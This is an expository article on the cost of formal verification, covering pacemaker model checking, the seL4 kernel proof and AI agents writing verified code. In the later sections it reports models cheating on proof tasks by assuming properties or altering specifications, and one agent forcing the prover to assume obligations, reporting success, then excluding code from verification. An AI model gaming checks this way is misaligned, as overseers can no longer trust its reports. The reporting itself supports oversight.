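Both rate limits hold throughout, because every gap is exactly 400 ms. A stricter upper limit would not solve the problem, since a patient climbing stairs may need the device to follow a fast atrium. Testing the device alone doesn't reveal the loop, because a tester who feeds in atrial beats and checks that a ventricular pulse follows each one will see correct behaviour every time. Jiang, Pajic and Mangharam (2011) concluded in *Model-based Closed-loop Testing of Implantable Pacemakers* that tests generated without regard to the patient's heart are not effective for such devices.

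To find the loop, the team asked UPPAAL whether the combined model has a run in which ventricular pulses and sensed atrial beats alternate forever without the rate dropping below the upper limit:

E[] (not PatternBroken and not TooSlow)

Here E[] means "there is a run in which this is true in every state". In the 2012 study, the team restricted the random heart to healthy behaviour by keeping each chamber's own beats more than 400 ms apart, and UPPAAL found no run that satisfied the formula. But in this model the atrium could beat only by its own clock, and nothing could carry a signal back from the ventricle. Jiang and colleagues added a component that conducts signals between the chambers in both directions, and UPPAAL then found the loop.

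The negative answer was true of the model but not of patients. The researchers recognised the mistake because cardiologists already knew about endless-loop tachycardia. If the condition had been unknown, the same result would have looked like evidence that the pacemaker was safe.

### How much of the heart to model

In the 2013 study, the team began with the unrestricted random heart and had the opposite problem. UPPAAL found a run straight away, but the run had two possible interpretations. The atrium might be racing by itself while the device followed it, or the signal might be going round the loop. Both happen in real patients, but the device speeds up a healthy heart only in the second case. The random heart has no path between the chambers, so the team could not tell from it which case the run represented.

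An over-approximation is a model that allows behaviour real hearts cannot produce. If UPPAAL finds no violation in such a model, no heart that the model covers can produce one, but any violation it finds may be a false alarm. An under-approximation leaves out some real behaviour. It raises fewer false alarms, but it can fail to cover some real patients, as the 2012 model did before the team added conduction. Jiang and colleagues needed a heart model general enough to cover all patients and detailed enough to tell one condition from another, and they concluded that no single model could do both.

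They therefore built a series of models. The most detailed represents the heart as many small pieces of tissue, each of which rests, conducts a signal and then recovers. A real heart has a very large number of pieces, and their connections and settings are hard or perhaps impossible to determine. The next model has a few nodes joined by conducting paths, much as cardiologists measure delays between a few electrodes. The team then merged similar locations and dropped the recovery periods, so that a path may carry or lose any signal. Finally, they removed the path, which left the random heart.

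At each step, the simpler model can do everything that the more detailed one can, with the same timing. This relation is called timed simulation. Suppose a simple heart H′ simulates a detailed heart H in this sense, and P is the pacemaker. For any property φ of the form "in every run",

if H′ with P satisfies φ, then H with P satisfies φ.

A violation in H′ does not carry over in this way, because the run that leads to it may be impossible in H. The team proved the simulation relations by hand, printing the proof for one step in full and stating that the others were similar. One simplification also assumes that the tissue it removes always recovers quickly enough not to block a signal, so the results may not hold for a heart where it doesn't.

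The team started with the simplest heart model and moved to a more detailed one whenever a counterexample was impossible or ambiguous. This is a version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and others had designed to run automatically. Jiang and colleagues did it by hand, using their knowledge of physiology to decide which counterexamples were possible.

The team got a false alarm when they studied supraventricular tachycardia, in which the atria beat too fast. The AV node normally protects the ventricles by letting only some of these beats through. A dual-chamber pacemaker can undo this protection because it paces the ventricle in response to atrial beats. When the team searched for this effect, UPPAAL first returned a run in which the heart itself conducted every rapid beat to the ventricle. This run was possible only because the model left out the time the AV node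 needs to recover. After the team restored the recovery periods, UPPAAL returned the run they were looking for, in which the pacemaker drove the ventricle too fast.

Manufacturers deal with this by making the pacemaker switch modes. The device counts atrial intervals shorter than 350 ms, which corresponds to about 170 beats per minute. If the fast rhythm persists, it stops following the atrium until the rhythm ends. After the team added this feature to the verified model, UPPAAL revealed two faults:

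- When the device returns to its normal mode, a different timer takes over the next ventricular pulse and counts from a different beat. The pulse can come up to 150 ms late. The gap can then approach 1,150 ms, or 52 beats per minute, which violates the lower limit that held for the basic pacemaker.
- The device ignores atrial beats that fall just after a ventricular beat, so it can mistake two short intervals for one long one. If this happens often enough, the device never switches modes and keeps pacing too fast.

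Jiang and colleagues cautioned that the actual pacemaker might not have these faults. They had an electronic heart that could interact with a real pacemaker, but they could not get the software details they needed to correct their model of the device. The evidence is therefore weaker than for the pump that turned 100.1 into 1,001, where the researchers confirmed the fault on the device. It does show that adding a feature to a verified design can break a property the design used to satisfy.

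The remedy for endless-loop tachycardia worked better. Once the device recognises the pattern, it extends the atrial refractory period to 500 ms for one cycle, so that the next backward signal does not trigger a pulse. With this feature in the model, both rate limits still held and UPPAAL no longer found an endless loop. But the team had to simplify the feature, because the manufacturer's version compares each backward delay with an earlier one from the same patient, and UPPAAL cannot store past clock values. The team used a fixed range of 150 to 200 ms instead, so the result does not cover a patient whose signal takes 220 ms.

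Jiang and colleagues wrote that the verified properties are "preserved for the real heart". This is reasonable for the rate limits, which they proved using a heart model that can produce any sequence of beats. The loop result depends on a much more restricted heart model, and only medical evidence can show which patients that model represents.

More detail also makes the search harder. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2007 master's thesis in which Wiggelinkhuizen modelled the firmware of a commercial pacemaker, the Vitatron DA+, together with its hardware and a heart. The check failed at high heart rates because of state explosion, though a check of one part of the firmware quickly found a known deadlock. Another group added the changing voltage of heart tissue to the model and then had to limit the length of the runs they searched. Jiang and colleagues thought this detail brought little benefit,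 since a pacemaker senses only when tissue becomes active.

*Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) replaced the manual refinement with rules that generate simpler heart models from an initial set. When the model checker finds a violation, the software looks for the most specific heart model in which it still occurs. This reduces the medical knowledge an engineer needs, but experts still have to judge whether the violating run could happen in a patient.

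### From the model to a chip

Pajic and colleagues built a translator, UPP2SF, to turn the verified model into a program. It converts UPPAAL automata into a chart in Stateflow, a commercial tool for simulating control logic, and another commercial tool then generates C code from the chart. UPP2SF keeps each automaton as a separate part of the chart, so the team could delete the heart model and turn its signals into inputs. That step had been error-prone for the pump.

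UPPAAL lets an automaton take an edge at any time while the guard holds, whereas Stateflow takes it as soon as the guard holds. Pajic and colleagues therefore aimed to reproduce only the UPPAAL run in which automata take every edge as early as possible. A property proved for every run also holds for that one. They showed that in this run every edge is taken at a whole-number time, provided no condition requires a clock to be strictly greater than some value. The program can then run once every millisecond without missing an edge.

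These arguments are proofs on paper, and they apply to the chart while it still contains the heart model. After removing the heart model, the team tested the pacemaker chart in simulation, and it passed. The code generator, the compiler and the operating system still have to be trusted. Translating by hand would probably have been worse, since an earlier Stateflow pacemaker that the researchers had designed by hand violated several requirements, in one case because a pulse came one step late.

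UPPAAL also treats the program as reacting instantly. On a small circuit board with an 8 MHz processor, the pacemaker code took 92 microseconds per run on average and 370 at most. That is well within the millisecond available, but when the team tested 13 timing requirements on the board using the exact times from the model, 7 failed. For example, if a heartbeat arrives just after a run has started, the program doesn't handle it until the next run, so the total delay with processing time can reach 1.232 ms.

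The physical device did not meet the exact timing properties that the team had proved, but all 13 requirements passed once the team allowed the ±4 ms tolerance that Boston Scientific's specification gives for these timers. The team also repeated the UPPAAL check with an extra millisecond of delay on the inputs.

### Ventilators and dialysis machines

More recent studies show how much there is to formalise in a device with more functions. Bonfanti and Gargantini wrote a case study of a mechanical lung ventilator for the 2024 ABZ conference, which covers a group of related formal methods. To simplify the machine, they left out audible alarms and the supervisor, a component that monitors the rest of the system. They also warned that their document was not a specification for a real ventilator.

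Even so, the document has 319 requirements, and the largest group, with 107, concerns the user interface, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025). The researchers formalised 121 requirements, mainly for the machine's functions and its controller, with FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in restricted English with a precise meaning. In *FRETting and Formal Modelling* (2024), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues then used the formalised requirements to guide a design model in Event-B, a method in which engineers add detail in steps and prove each step consistent with the last. Concentrating on the controller is understandable, but the number-entry faults in infusion pumps were in the user interface.

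Automatic translation may reduce this work. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that turned all 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine into a single model at the first attempt, which a logic solver could then check. The solver found no contradictions, but found two requirements that already followed from the others. An engineer has to decide whether such an overlap is intentional or whether another requirement is too strong.

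The 64 requirements describe what the machine must do. Removing fluid too quickly can make a patient's blood pressure fall, but showing that the requirements are consistent does not establish what rate is safe for a particular patient. As with the pacemaker, proving that a rate is safe would require a model of the patient.

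## The seL4 kernel: the cost of a complete proof by hand

The pump and pacemaker teams verified models, then relied on code generators, arguments on paper and tests to get from the model to a working program. The seL4 developers wrote a machine-checked proof about the C code itself. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault in the kernel can therefore disrupt every other program on the machine.

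Most kernels are far too large for a complete proof. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as they could out of the privileged part of the operating system. It provides threads (sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor), separate areas of memory, messages between programs, and capabilities (tokens that give a program specific rights over an object). All device drivers except the timer's run as ordinary programs. This left a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

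Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means that the C code always behaves as its specification describes. They wrote the proof by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### One system call at three levels

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, describes what each operation does. The executable specification describes how, in 13,000 lines that a tool generated from a Haskell prototype. The kernel's designers could run this prototype on simulated hardware. The third description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

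A detailed description refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that can happen in the detailed one. For example, a thread uses the system call *yield* to give up the processor so that the kernel can choose the next thread to run. In the abstract specification, the kernel may choose any ready thread or the idle thread, which does no work. In the executable specification, the kernel searches a set of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code performs the same search with arrays and pointers.

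Suppose threads 1 and 2 are ready, thread 1 has the higher priority, and thread 3 is waiting for a message. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick thread 1, thread 2 or the idle thread. The C code picks thread 1, so it complies. If a bug made it pick thread 3, no step in the specification would match and the proof would fail.

To cover every situation, the team defined a relation R between abstract and concrete states. For *yield*, R has to connect the queues to the set of ready threads. Whenever R(σ, s) holds for an abstract state σ and a concrete state s, and the concrete kernel can move from s to s′, the proof must show that

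the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If R holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps. The timed simulation between heart models in the pacemaker study is the same kind of relation. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

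Like the pump controller that never starts the motor, a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the abstract rule for choosing a thread. The executable specification rules this out, but it is longer, and anyone who wants to know which thread will run has to read it.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and never follows an invalid pointer, and no program can subvert it with malformed arguments. Like the pump's environment model, the model of user programs is loose. It allows them to do anything within their reach, so the theorem covers buggy and malicious programs too.

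### Twenty person-years

Klein and colleagues broke down the effort as follows, where a person-year is one person's work for a year.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.6 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and research | 9 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |

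The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, five times as long as the kernel. With the reusable tools, the figure is about 20.

Much of this effort went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every kernel operation. One invariant is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement proof.

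The complete proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, states that the proof covers only 7,500 of those lines, which raises the ratio to 27. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives 480,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code, or 48 to 1, but that total includes specifications and later security proofs.

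Klein and colleagues estimated that a kernel similar to seL4 would take 8 person-years with the same methods, 6 of them for the proof. They called this only twice the effort of ordinary development, because a standard estimating tool gave 4 person-years for a conventional kernel of this size. But seL4 itself took 2.2 person-years to write, and by that measure the verified version would take almost four times as much effort. The 8 person-year estimate also assumed that the developers already had the team's tools and experience.

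The 2009 paper's comparison with certified software also needs correcting. It gave an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, called that figure an embarrassing typo and changed it to $1,000. They put seL4's own cost at $362 per line, so it still looks cheaper than certified software, but by a factor of about three rather than almost thirty.

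Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to port the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one part of the code checked for zero.

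### The price of a change

When the kernel changes, somebody has to repair every affected part of the proof. Small local optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify.

Larger changes could take years of work. While completing the kernel, the team added interrupts and realistic memory management. This changed 12 percent of the Haskell code and added another 37 percent. The design and programming took several months, and the proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the team's verification effort until then.

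A much smaller change took almost as much work. To make replies to messages faster, the team introduced capabilities that the kernel creates on the fly and deletes after one use. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke some of the proof's strict invariants for creating and deleting capabilities, because the kernel now did both in the middle of a message. Repairing the invariants and proving them again for the whole kernel took about one person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

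A new requirement can also take a lot of work even when the code hardly changes. Users wanted to know that programs on seL4 were isolated from each other, which functional correctness does not directly establish. The team first proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data the access policy allows it to. This took only 7.4 person-months because they could prove it about the abstract specification, and refinement carried the result over to the C code.

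Confidentiality, which prevents one program from obtaining another's secrets, was harder to prove. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also lets it pick based on a secret, which another program could then infer from which thread runs. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler and proving confidentiality brought the total to 40.7 person-months.

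Maintaining the proof also delays some improvements to the verified kernel. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that the verified kernel's fast route for messages took 227 processor cycles, while their best unverified version took 188. They saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the route depends on the processor model and keeps changing, so the verified version lags behind. However, the team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which removes one common reason for changing it.

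### What the 2009 proof assumed

The proof covered the kernel only down to its C code. It assumed that the compiler translated that code correctly, that the 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware worked, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. These all belonged to the trusted base, along with about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof left out.

The team later removed the compiler and the linker, which assembles the final program, from this list. In about two person-years, they built an automatic method for showing that the binary code for an ARM processor does what the C code means. The check uses solvers outside Isabelle, so the result is not a single Isabelle theorem, but it connects logically to the earlier proof. They found no real compiler faults, only harmless mismatches between the compiler's interpretation of C and their own.

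The other assumptions remained in 2014. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a set of slides from October 2019, still lists the start-up code as unverified. According to the slides, the hardware that manages memory is modelled only abstractly, and the proof does not rule out timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The seL4 project therefore continues to test the kernel, including code that the proof assumes is correct.

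An experiment with CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, shows why such tests are worthwhile. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers fed randomly generated programs to many compilers. The bugs they found in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. They found none in the verified middle of the compiler, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

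### Attacking a helicopter

From about 2013, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how much a verified kernel could protect a system made mostly of ordinary software. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight, and according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

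Engineers then rebuilt the software of each aircraft's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and passes commands to a separate flight computer. They put the camera software and a complete Linux system in one compartment on top of seL4, and kept the ground communication software outside that compartment. The attackers got another six weeks and the new source code. This time they also got administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it.

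They could not break into the aircraft remotely, get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. During one quadcopter flight, they destroyed the camera application from inside, and the aircraft kept flying. In February 2017, the helicopter completed a flight in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. A safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls.

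The isolation between compartments already had a proof behind it. The test mattered more for everything around the proof, where a wrong setting or a forgotten connection could have made the isolation useless, and much of that was unverified:

- Linux and the camera software had no proof at all, and the engineers expected them to have weaknesses.
- The network component was ordinary C code. An attacker who controlled it could tamper with messages, but encryption prevented false commands from being accepted.
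- The software for communication, encryption and managing the mission was in a language that rules out certain memory errors and crashes. The team did not prove that it did the right thing.
- The program that sets up the compartments had a proof for a precise model, but not for its actual code.

The tests also excluded radio jamming, and DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct.

This approach works when isolating components is enough to ensure the required property. A hijacked camera could still send false images, so the mission software had to check what it received. seL4's theorem does not help decide whether an image shows a clear landing site.

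### Why effort grows faster than code

seL4 has 23 lines of proof per line of code. Microkerneldude's blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) argues that proof does not grow in proportion to code, so multiplying this ratio by the size of another program does not give a meaningful estimate of its proof. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. The study used 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

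A statement twice as long therefore tends to need a proof four times as long. This measurement covers individual lemmas, so the effort of proving a whole system depends on how well it divides into parts. By the same rule, one statement of size 10 needs 100 units of proof, while ten separate statements of size 1 need 10 in total.

CompCert is easy to verify in parts because it translates a program in more than ten independent passes, each with its own proof. Its correctness is also easy to state, since the translated program only has to behave as the original allows. Fisher and colleagues put the effort at three person-years. They suggest that seL4 took more effort partly because correct behaviour for a kernel takes so long to write down, and partly because the parts of a microkernel depend on each other.

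Global invariants are the clearest form of this dependence. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, including those that concern other features, so going from 10 operations and 10 invariants to 20 of each raises the number of combinations to check from 100 to 400. Many of these checks are trivial, which may be why seL4's largest extension, with 37 percent more code, added only about a third to the verification effort. The new reply capabilities took far more effort relative to the amount of new code because they broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on.

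Concurrency makes the problem worse. If another thread can run between two steps of an operation, the first step must leave the system in a valid state for any code that might run next, and that code must preserve what the second step needs. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Klein and colleagues largely avoided this by designing for a single processor and disabling interrupts for most of the time the kernel runs. During long operations, the kernel checks for interrupts at a few chosen points, and if it finds one, it leaves the operation and restarts it later. Software that has to use several processors, or respond to many devices without delay, may not be able to do this.

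Requirements also change over the life of a system, and the longer a proof has been growing, the more of it a new requirement can affect. Better tools reduce the effort each proof takes. Klein (2017) considered a fivefold reduction achievable, and language models can now prove some of seL4's lemmas. But if effort grows with the square of the statement's size, a fivefold reduction allows a statement only about 2.2 times as large for the same effort.

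## Verified programs written by AI agents: what has become cheaper

The hand-written proof for seL4 took five times as much work as the kernel. AI coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, can now do much of this work. The agent receives a specification or a published standard, writes code and a proof, and runs a proof checker. The checker rejects any step that does not follow and reports where the proof failed, sometimes with a counterexample. The agent then changes the code or the proof and runs the checker again.

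A wrong proof only wastes time in this loop. If a sound checker rejects 255 attempts and accepts the 256th, the theorem is as well established as if an expert had proved it on the first try. A wrong specification is more dangerous, because the checker has nothing to compare it with and will accept any valid proof that the program meets it.

The loop also depends on the agent not changing the specification. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models cheated on proof tasks for Rust programs. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated in 14 percent of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 in 7 percent and GPT-5 in 2 percent. The models made the verifier assume a property, marked whole functions as verified, or changed the conditions that a function had to meet. A separate program can detect such changes, and with a prompt to run it, every model's rate fell below 1.5 percent.

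### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software from the German company secunet, nearly all of it written and verified by AI agents. The software includes encryption, signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, the protocols behind secure websites and remote logins, and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. The agents used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp switched models mainly to save money and saw no change in quality. A human supervisor gave strategic hints and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

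The software is written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for formal analysis. A tool called GNATprove splits verification into proof obligations, small logical statements such as "this index stays inside the array", and passes them to automatic solvers. Some of these obligations together establish the absence of run-time errors, meaning that no number overflows and the program never reads outside an array or uses a variable before it has a value. A program with this guarantee can still compute the wrong answer, and ruling that out takes a proof of functional correctness, as for seL4.

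| Software | Proof obligations | Functional correctness | Only absence of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Ed25519 signatures, nearly all of the post-quantum code |
| Hash map | 5,039 | All of it | – |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | 3,496 | – | All of it |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | Parsing of certificates and web requests | Code that handles signatures |
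| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | 2,039 | – | All of it |
| SSH, for remote logins | 1,190 | – | All of it |

GNATprove discharged all 49,280 obligations, of which 44,241 come from code the agents wrote. The rest come from a hash map written by a person. The total mixes both kinds of obligation, so it does not measure how much of the software is proved to compute the right result. None of the network protocols has been proved to follow its standard or to be secure.

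Two obligations were too hard for the automatic solvers. The agent proved them in Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, after Philipp gave it an instruction file for writing such proofs. The agent had a similar file for SPARK and, after each project, updated that file with what it had learned.

Philipp estimates that verification by hand takes 20 to 40 times as many working hours as supervising agents on a comparable task. The estimate comes from a single program, an implementation of the post-quantum scheme FrodoKEM. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The supervisor spent about six hours on the agent's version, which gives a ratio of 40. Including the time spent on review and on building up the instruction file lowers the ratio to about 20.

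Philipp calls this comparison illustrative only. It counts human hours but not model fees, which were small. FrodoKEM, another post-quantum scheme and the SSH prototype together cost 150 euros and needed 16 hours of supervision. The comparison also uses a junior developer as its baseline, who would work more slowly than an experienced one. Neither version of FrodoKEM had a functional proof, so the ratio doesn't apply to the kind of proof seL4 has.

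### Defects that passed every proof

The agent's FrodoKEM code always packed two bits of a message into each number it sent, which is correct for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets but wrong for the larger ones. None of GNATprove's proof obligations covered the number of bits, so every proof succeeded. The code also passed the official test vectors, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs, for the smallest set. Only the vectors for the larger sets revealed the mistake.

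A second defect was in SSH. Both ends of an SSH connection compute their encryption keys by hashing four values joined end to end: a shared secret K, a hash H of the opening exchange, a letter X that says which key is meant, and a session identifier. The standard and the agent's code differed in their order:

standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

agent: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening exchange worked because it depends on H, not on these keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had tested its code only against another copy of the same code, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

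FrodoKEM and SSH had proofs only about run-time errors, so the specification that would have exposed these defects was missing. Philipp instead presents the FrodoKEM mistake as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A functional proof against a correct specification of the standard would have caught both defects, but an agent that misreads a standard when writing the code may misread it the same way when writing the specification. Philipp obtained functional proofs for the cryptographic routines whose mathematics was simple enough to model.

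Functional proofs, including seL4's, also don't cover timing channels. Philipp used two testing tools to look for timing leaks and made their result a pass/fail check in the loop. Passing is evidence that the code has no such leaks, but it doesn't prove it.

The agent also weakened the checks. In an early version of a post-quantum scheme, it could not prove some obligations, so it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume them, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned that command in the instruction file, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification altogether. Some code has to be excluded, such as the part that accesses the network hardware through the operating system, so exclusions can't be banned automatically and a person still has to read the list of them.

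### Proving what people had already specified

In three other studies, the models did not choose what to prove. Yang and colleagues took 849 functions from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software, deleted the proofs and asked models to write new ones. The blog post *lf-lean*, by the verification company Theorem Labs, describes translating a textbook's definitions and theorem statements from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each translation means the same as the original. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to prove theorems from seL4.

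| Study | Task | Model | Result | Who wrote the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp | Write and verify security software from published standards | GPT-5.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | All 44,241 obligations proved | The agent, with human review |
| Yang and colleagues | Supply 849 missing proofs in Rust systems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of four | 81% | The systems' developers |
| Theorem Labs | Translate 1,276 statements and prove each translation equivalent | Several unnamed frontier models | 97% without help | A program, from the original text |
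| Zhang and colleagues | Prove 660 existing seL4 theorems | Their own model with 7 billion parameters | 52% | The seL4 developers |

The Rust tasks were large, averaging 947 lines, about half of them specification. Sonnet 4.5 did best in the simplest setup, an ordinary coding agent with access to the verifier, its standard library and the program that detects cheating. It took an average of 7.2 minutes and $5.61 per task. One of the systems, Atmosphere, is an operating system that had not been published when the models came out. Sonnet 4.5 still proved 83 percent of its tasks, so it can't have relied on remembering the answers.

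It did worst on a controller for managing groups of computers, proving only 37 percent. Many of the failures needed an inductive invariant, a statement strong enough that every step of the program preserves it. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and increases by 2, and the goal is to prove that it never reaches 7. "The counter is not 7" is true but not strong enough, because a counter at 5 also satisfies it and would reach 7 at the next step. Someone has to think of the stronger statement that the counter is always even. The models in this study were therefore weak at establishing invariants, which took most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof.

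Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, and later models probably do better. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave GPT-5.4 up to 50 calls for each of 423 Lean specifications. The model produced a program and a valid proof for 95.0 percent of them. The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

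Yang and colleagues also made the tasks easier by copying everything relevant to each function into one file. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 all of Atmosphere, which has more than 150 files, it completed one of two tasks it had solved before. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost more than $40 before the coding tool hit its usage limit.

The model's 341 successful seL4 proofs contain 670 steps, about two each. The model also received the definitions and earlier lemmas that the human proofs had used. In a group of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. On theorems that connect the executable specification to the C code, it succeeded 28 percent of the time. Working out which lemmas a theorem needs, and proving those first, is a large part of the work on a real system, so the seL4 result does not mean that a model can now do half of what took the seL4 team many years.

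Zhang and colleagues counted a theorem as proved if any of up to 256 attempts passed the checker. The score was 52 percent by this measure and 37 percent with five attempts. A small model makes so many attempts affordable, and it can run on an organisation's own computers, which matters if the code is confidential.

Theorem Labs defined once what makes a translation correct, instead of writing 1,276 specifications. Its software compiles each Lean translation back into Rocq and requires a proof that the result is equivalent to the original. All true statements are equivalent in the usual mathematical sense, so "1 = 1" would count as a valid translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also required the parts of each statement to match. The method depends on an existing original whose meaning is assumed to be correct.

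The agents completed 1,237 statements unaided. Six more were too hard for them, and another 33 depended on those six. After a person solved the six in about 15 hours, the agents finished the rest. Breaking up the work was essential because no attempt succeeded when a model had to translate more than nine connected statements at once. The agents received the earlier translations, already checked, and worked on one new statement at a time.

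### How much work the agents saved

Theorem Labs compares its 15 hours with an estimated 2.75 person-years of work by hand and calls this a 350-fold speed-up. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and exclude the time spent building the software that generates the specifications and checks the results. The company could reuse that software on other translations.

The estimate for manual work is also unreliable. It relies on a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year in earlier projects, including seL4. At that rate, the textbook's 6,000 lines would take 2.3 person-years, close to the 2.5 that the company gives for verification. But the company's appendix applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof the agents produced, which would take 84 person-years. Neither calculation measures how long an expert would need to translate this textbook, so the figure of 350 is mostly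 a guess.

The estimated saving was smaller in a project that included more of the thinking. According to slides by the developers of Lean, the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude to formalise and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker prevents conflicting uses of the same data. This work took 27 working days, and Sergey estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, or four to five times as long. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

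Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, tested how far an expert could get by writing only specifications. He had an agent write a small program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and prove it correct. This was considerably faster than writing both the program and the proof by hand, but he thought writing the program by hand without a proof would have been faster still. He guessed that the proofs used about a hundred times as many tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for models) as the code. This was a single small experiment, and Spiwack notes that he sells services in this field.

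If Spiwack's experience is typical, AI has reduced the work of proof for teams that would have verified their code anyway, but verification would still be extra work for a team content with ordinary testing. He was more positive about maintenance. When he changed the code, the agent repaired the affected proofs, including in files he would otherwise have had to find and edit himself. For a system like seL4, where even a small change could take a person-year of proof repair, that could matter more than the work of writing the first proof.

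### A verified zlib and the code beneath it

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and its proofs. Its bugs were outside the proved code. Fonseca and colleagues likewise found no bugs in the protocols that people had verified.

The theorem that decompression undoes compression at first had a fixed size limit, and a later version in the slides by Lean's developers lets the caller choose the limit. The theorem alone does not require any compression, since a program that returns its input unchanged would also satisfy it. This gap is harmless here because the agents' program also had proofs about the compression format and passed the test suite.

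The theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip did not produce. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in malformed data, for about 19 hours. The author had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up early on learning that the code was verified. A 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes exposed the memory error.

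lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems, passed this number to Lean's runtime without comparing it with the size of the file. The runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The sum was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes of memory and then allowed up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes to be read into them. With a somewhat smaller claim of several exabytes, nothing wraps around, but the program asks for more memory than the computer has and crashes.

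An unverified reader had to accept the ZIP file before the file could trigger the fault in the runtime. A reader proved to reject impossible sizes would have blocked this file, but the runtime fault would have remained. That fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the finding was written up.

### Whether specifications are now the harder part

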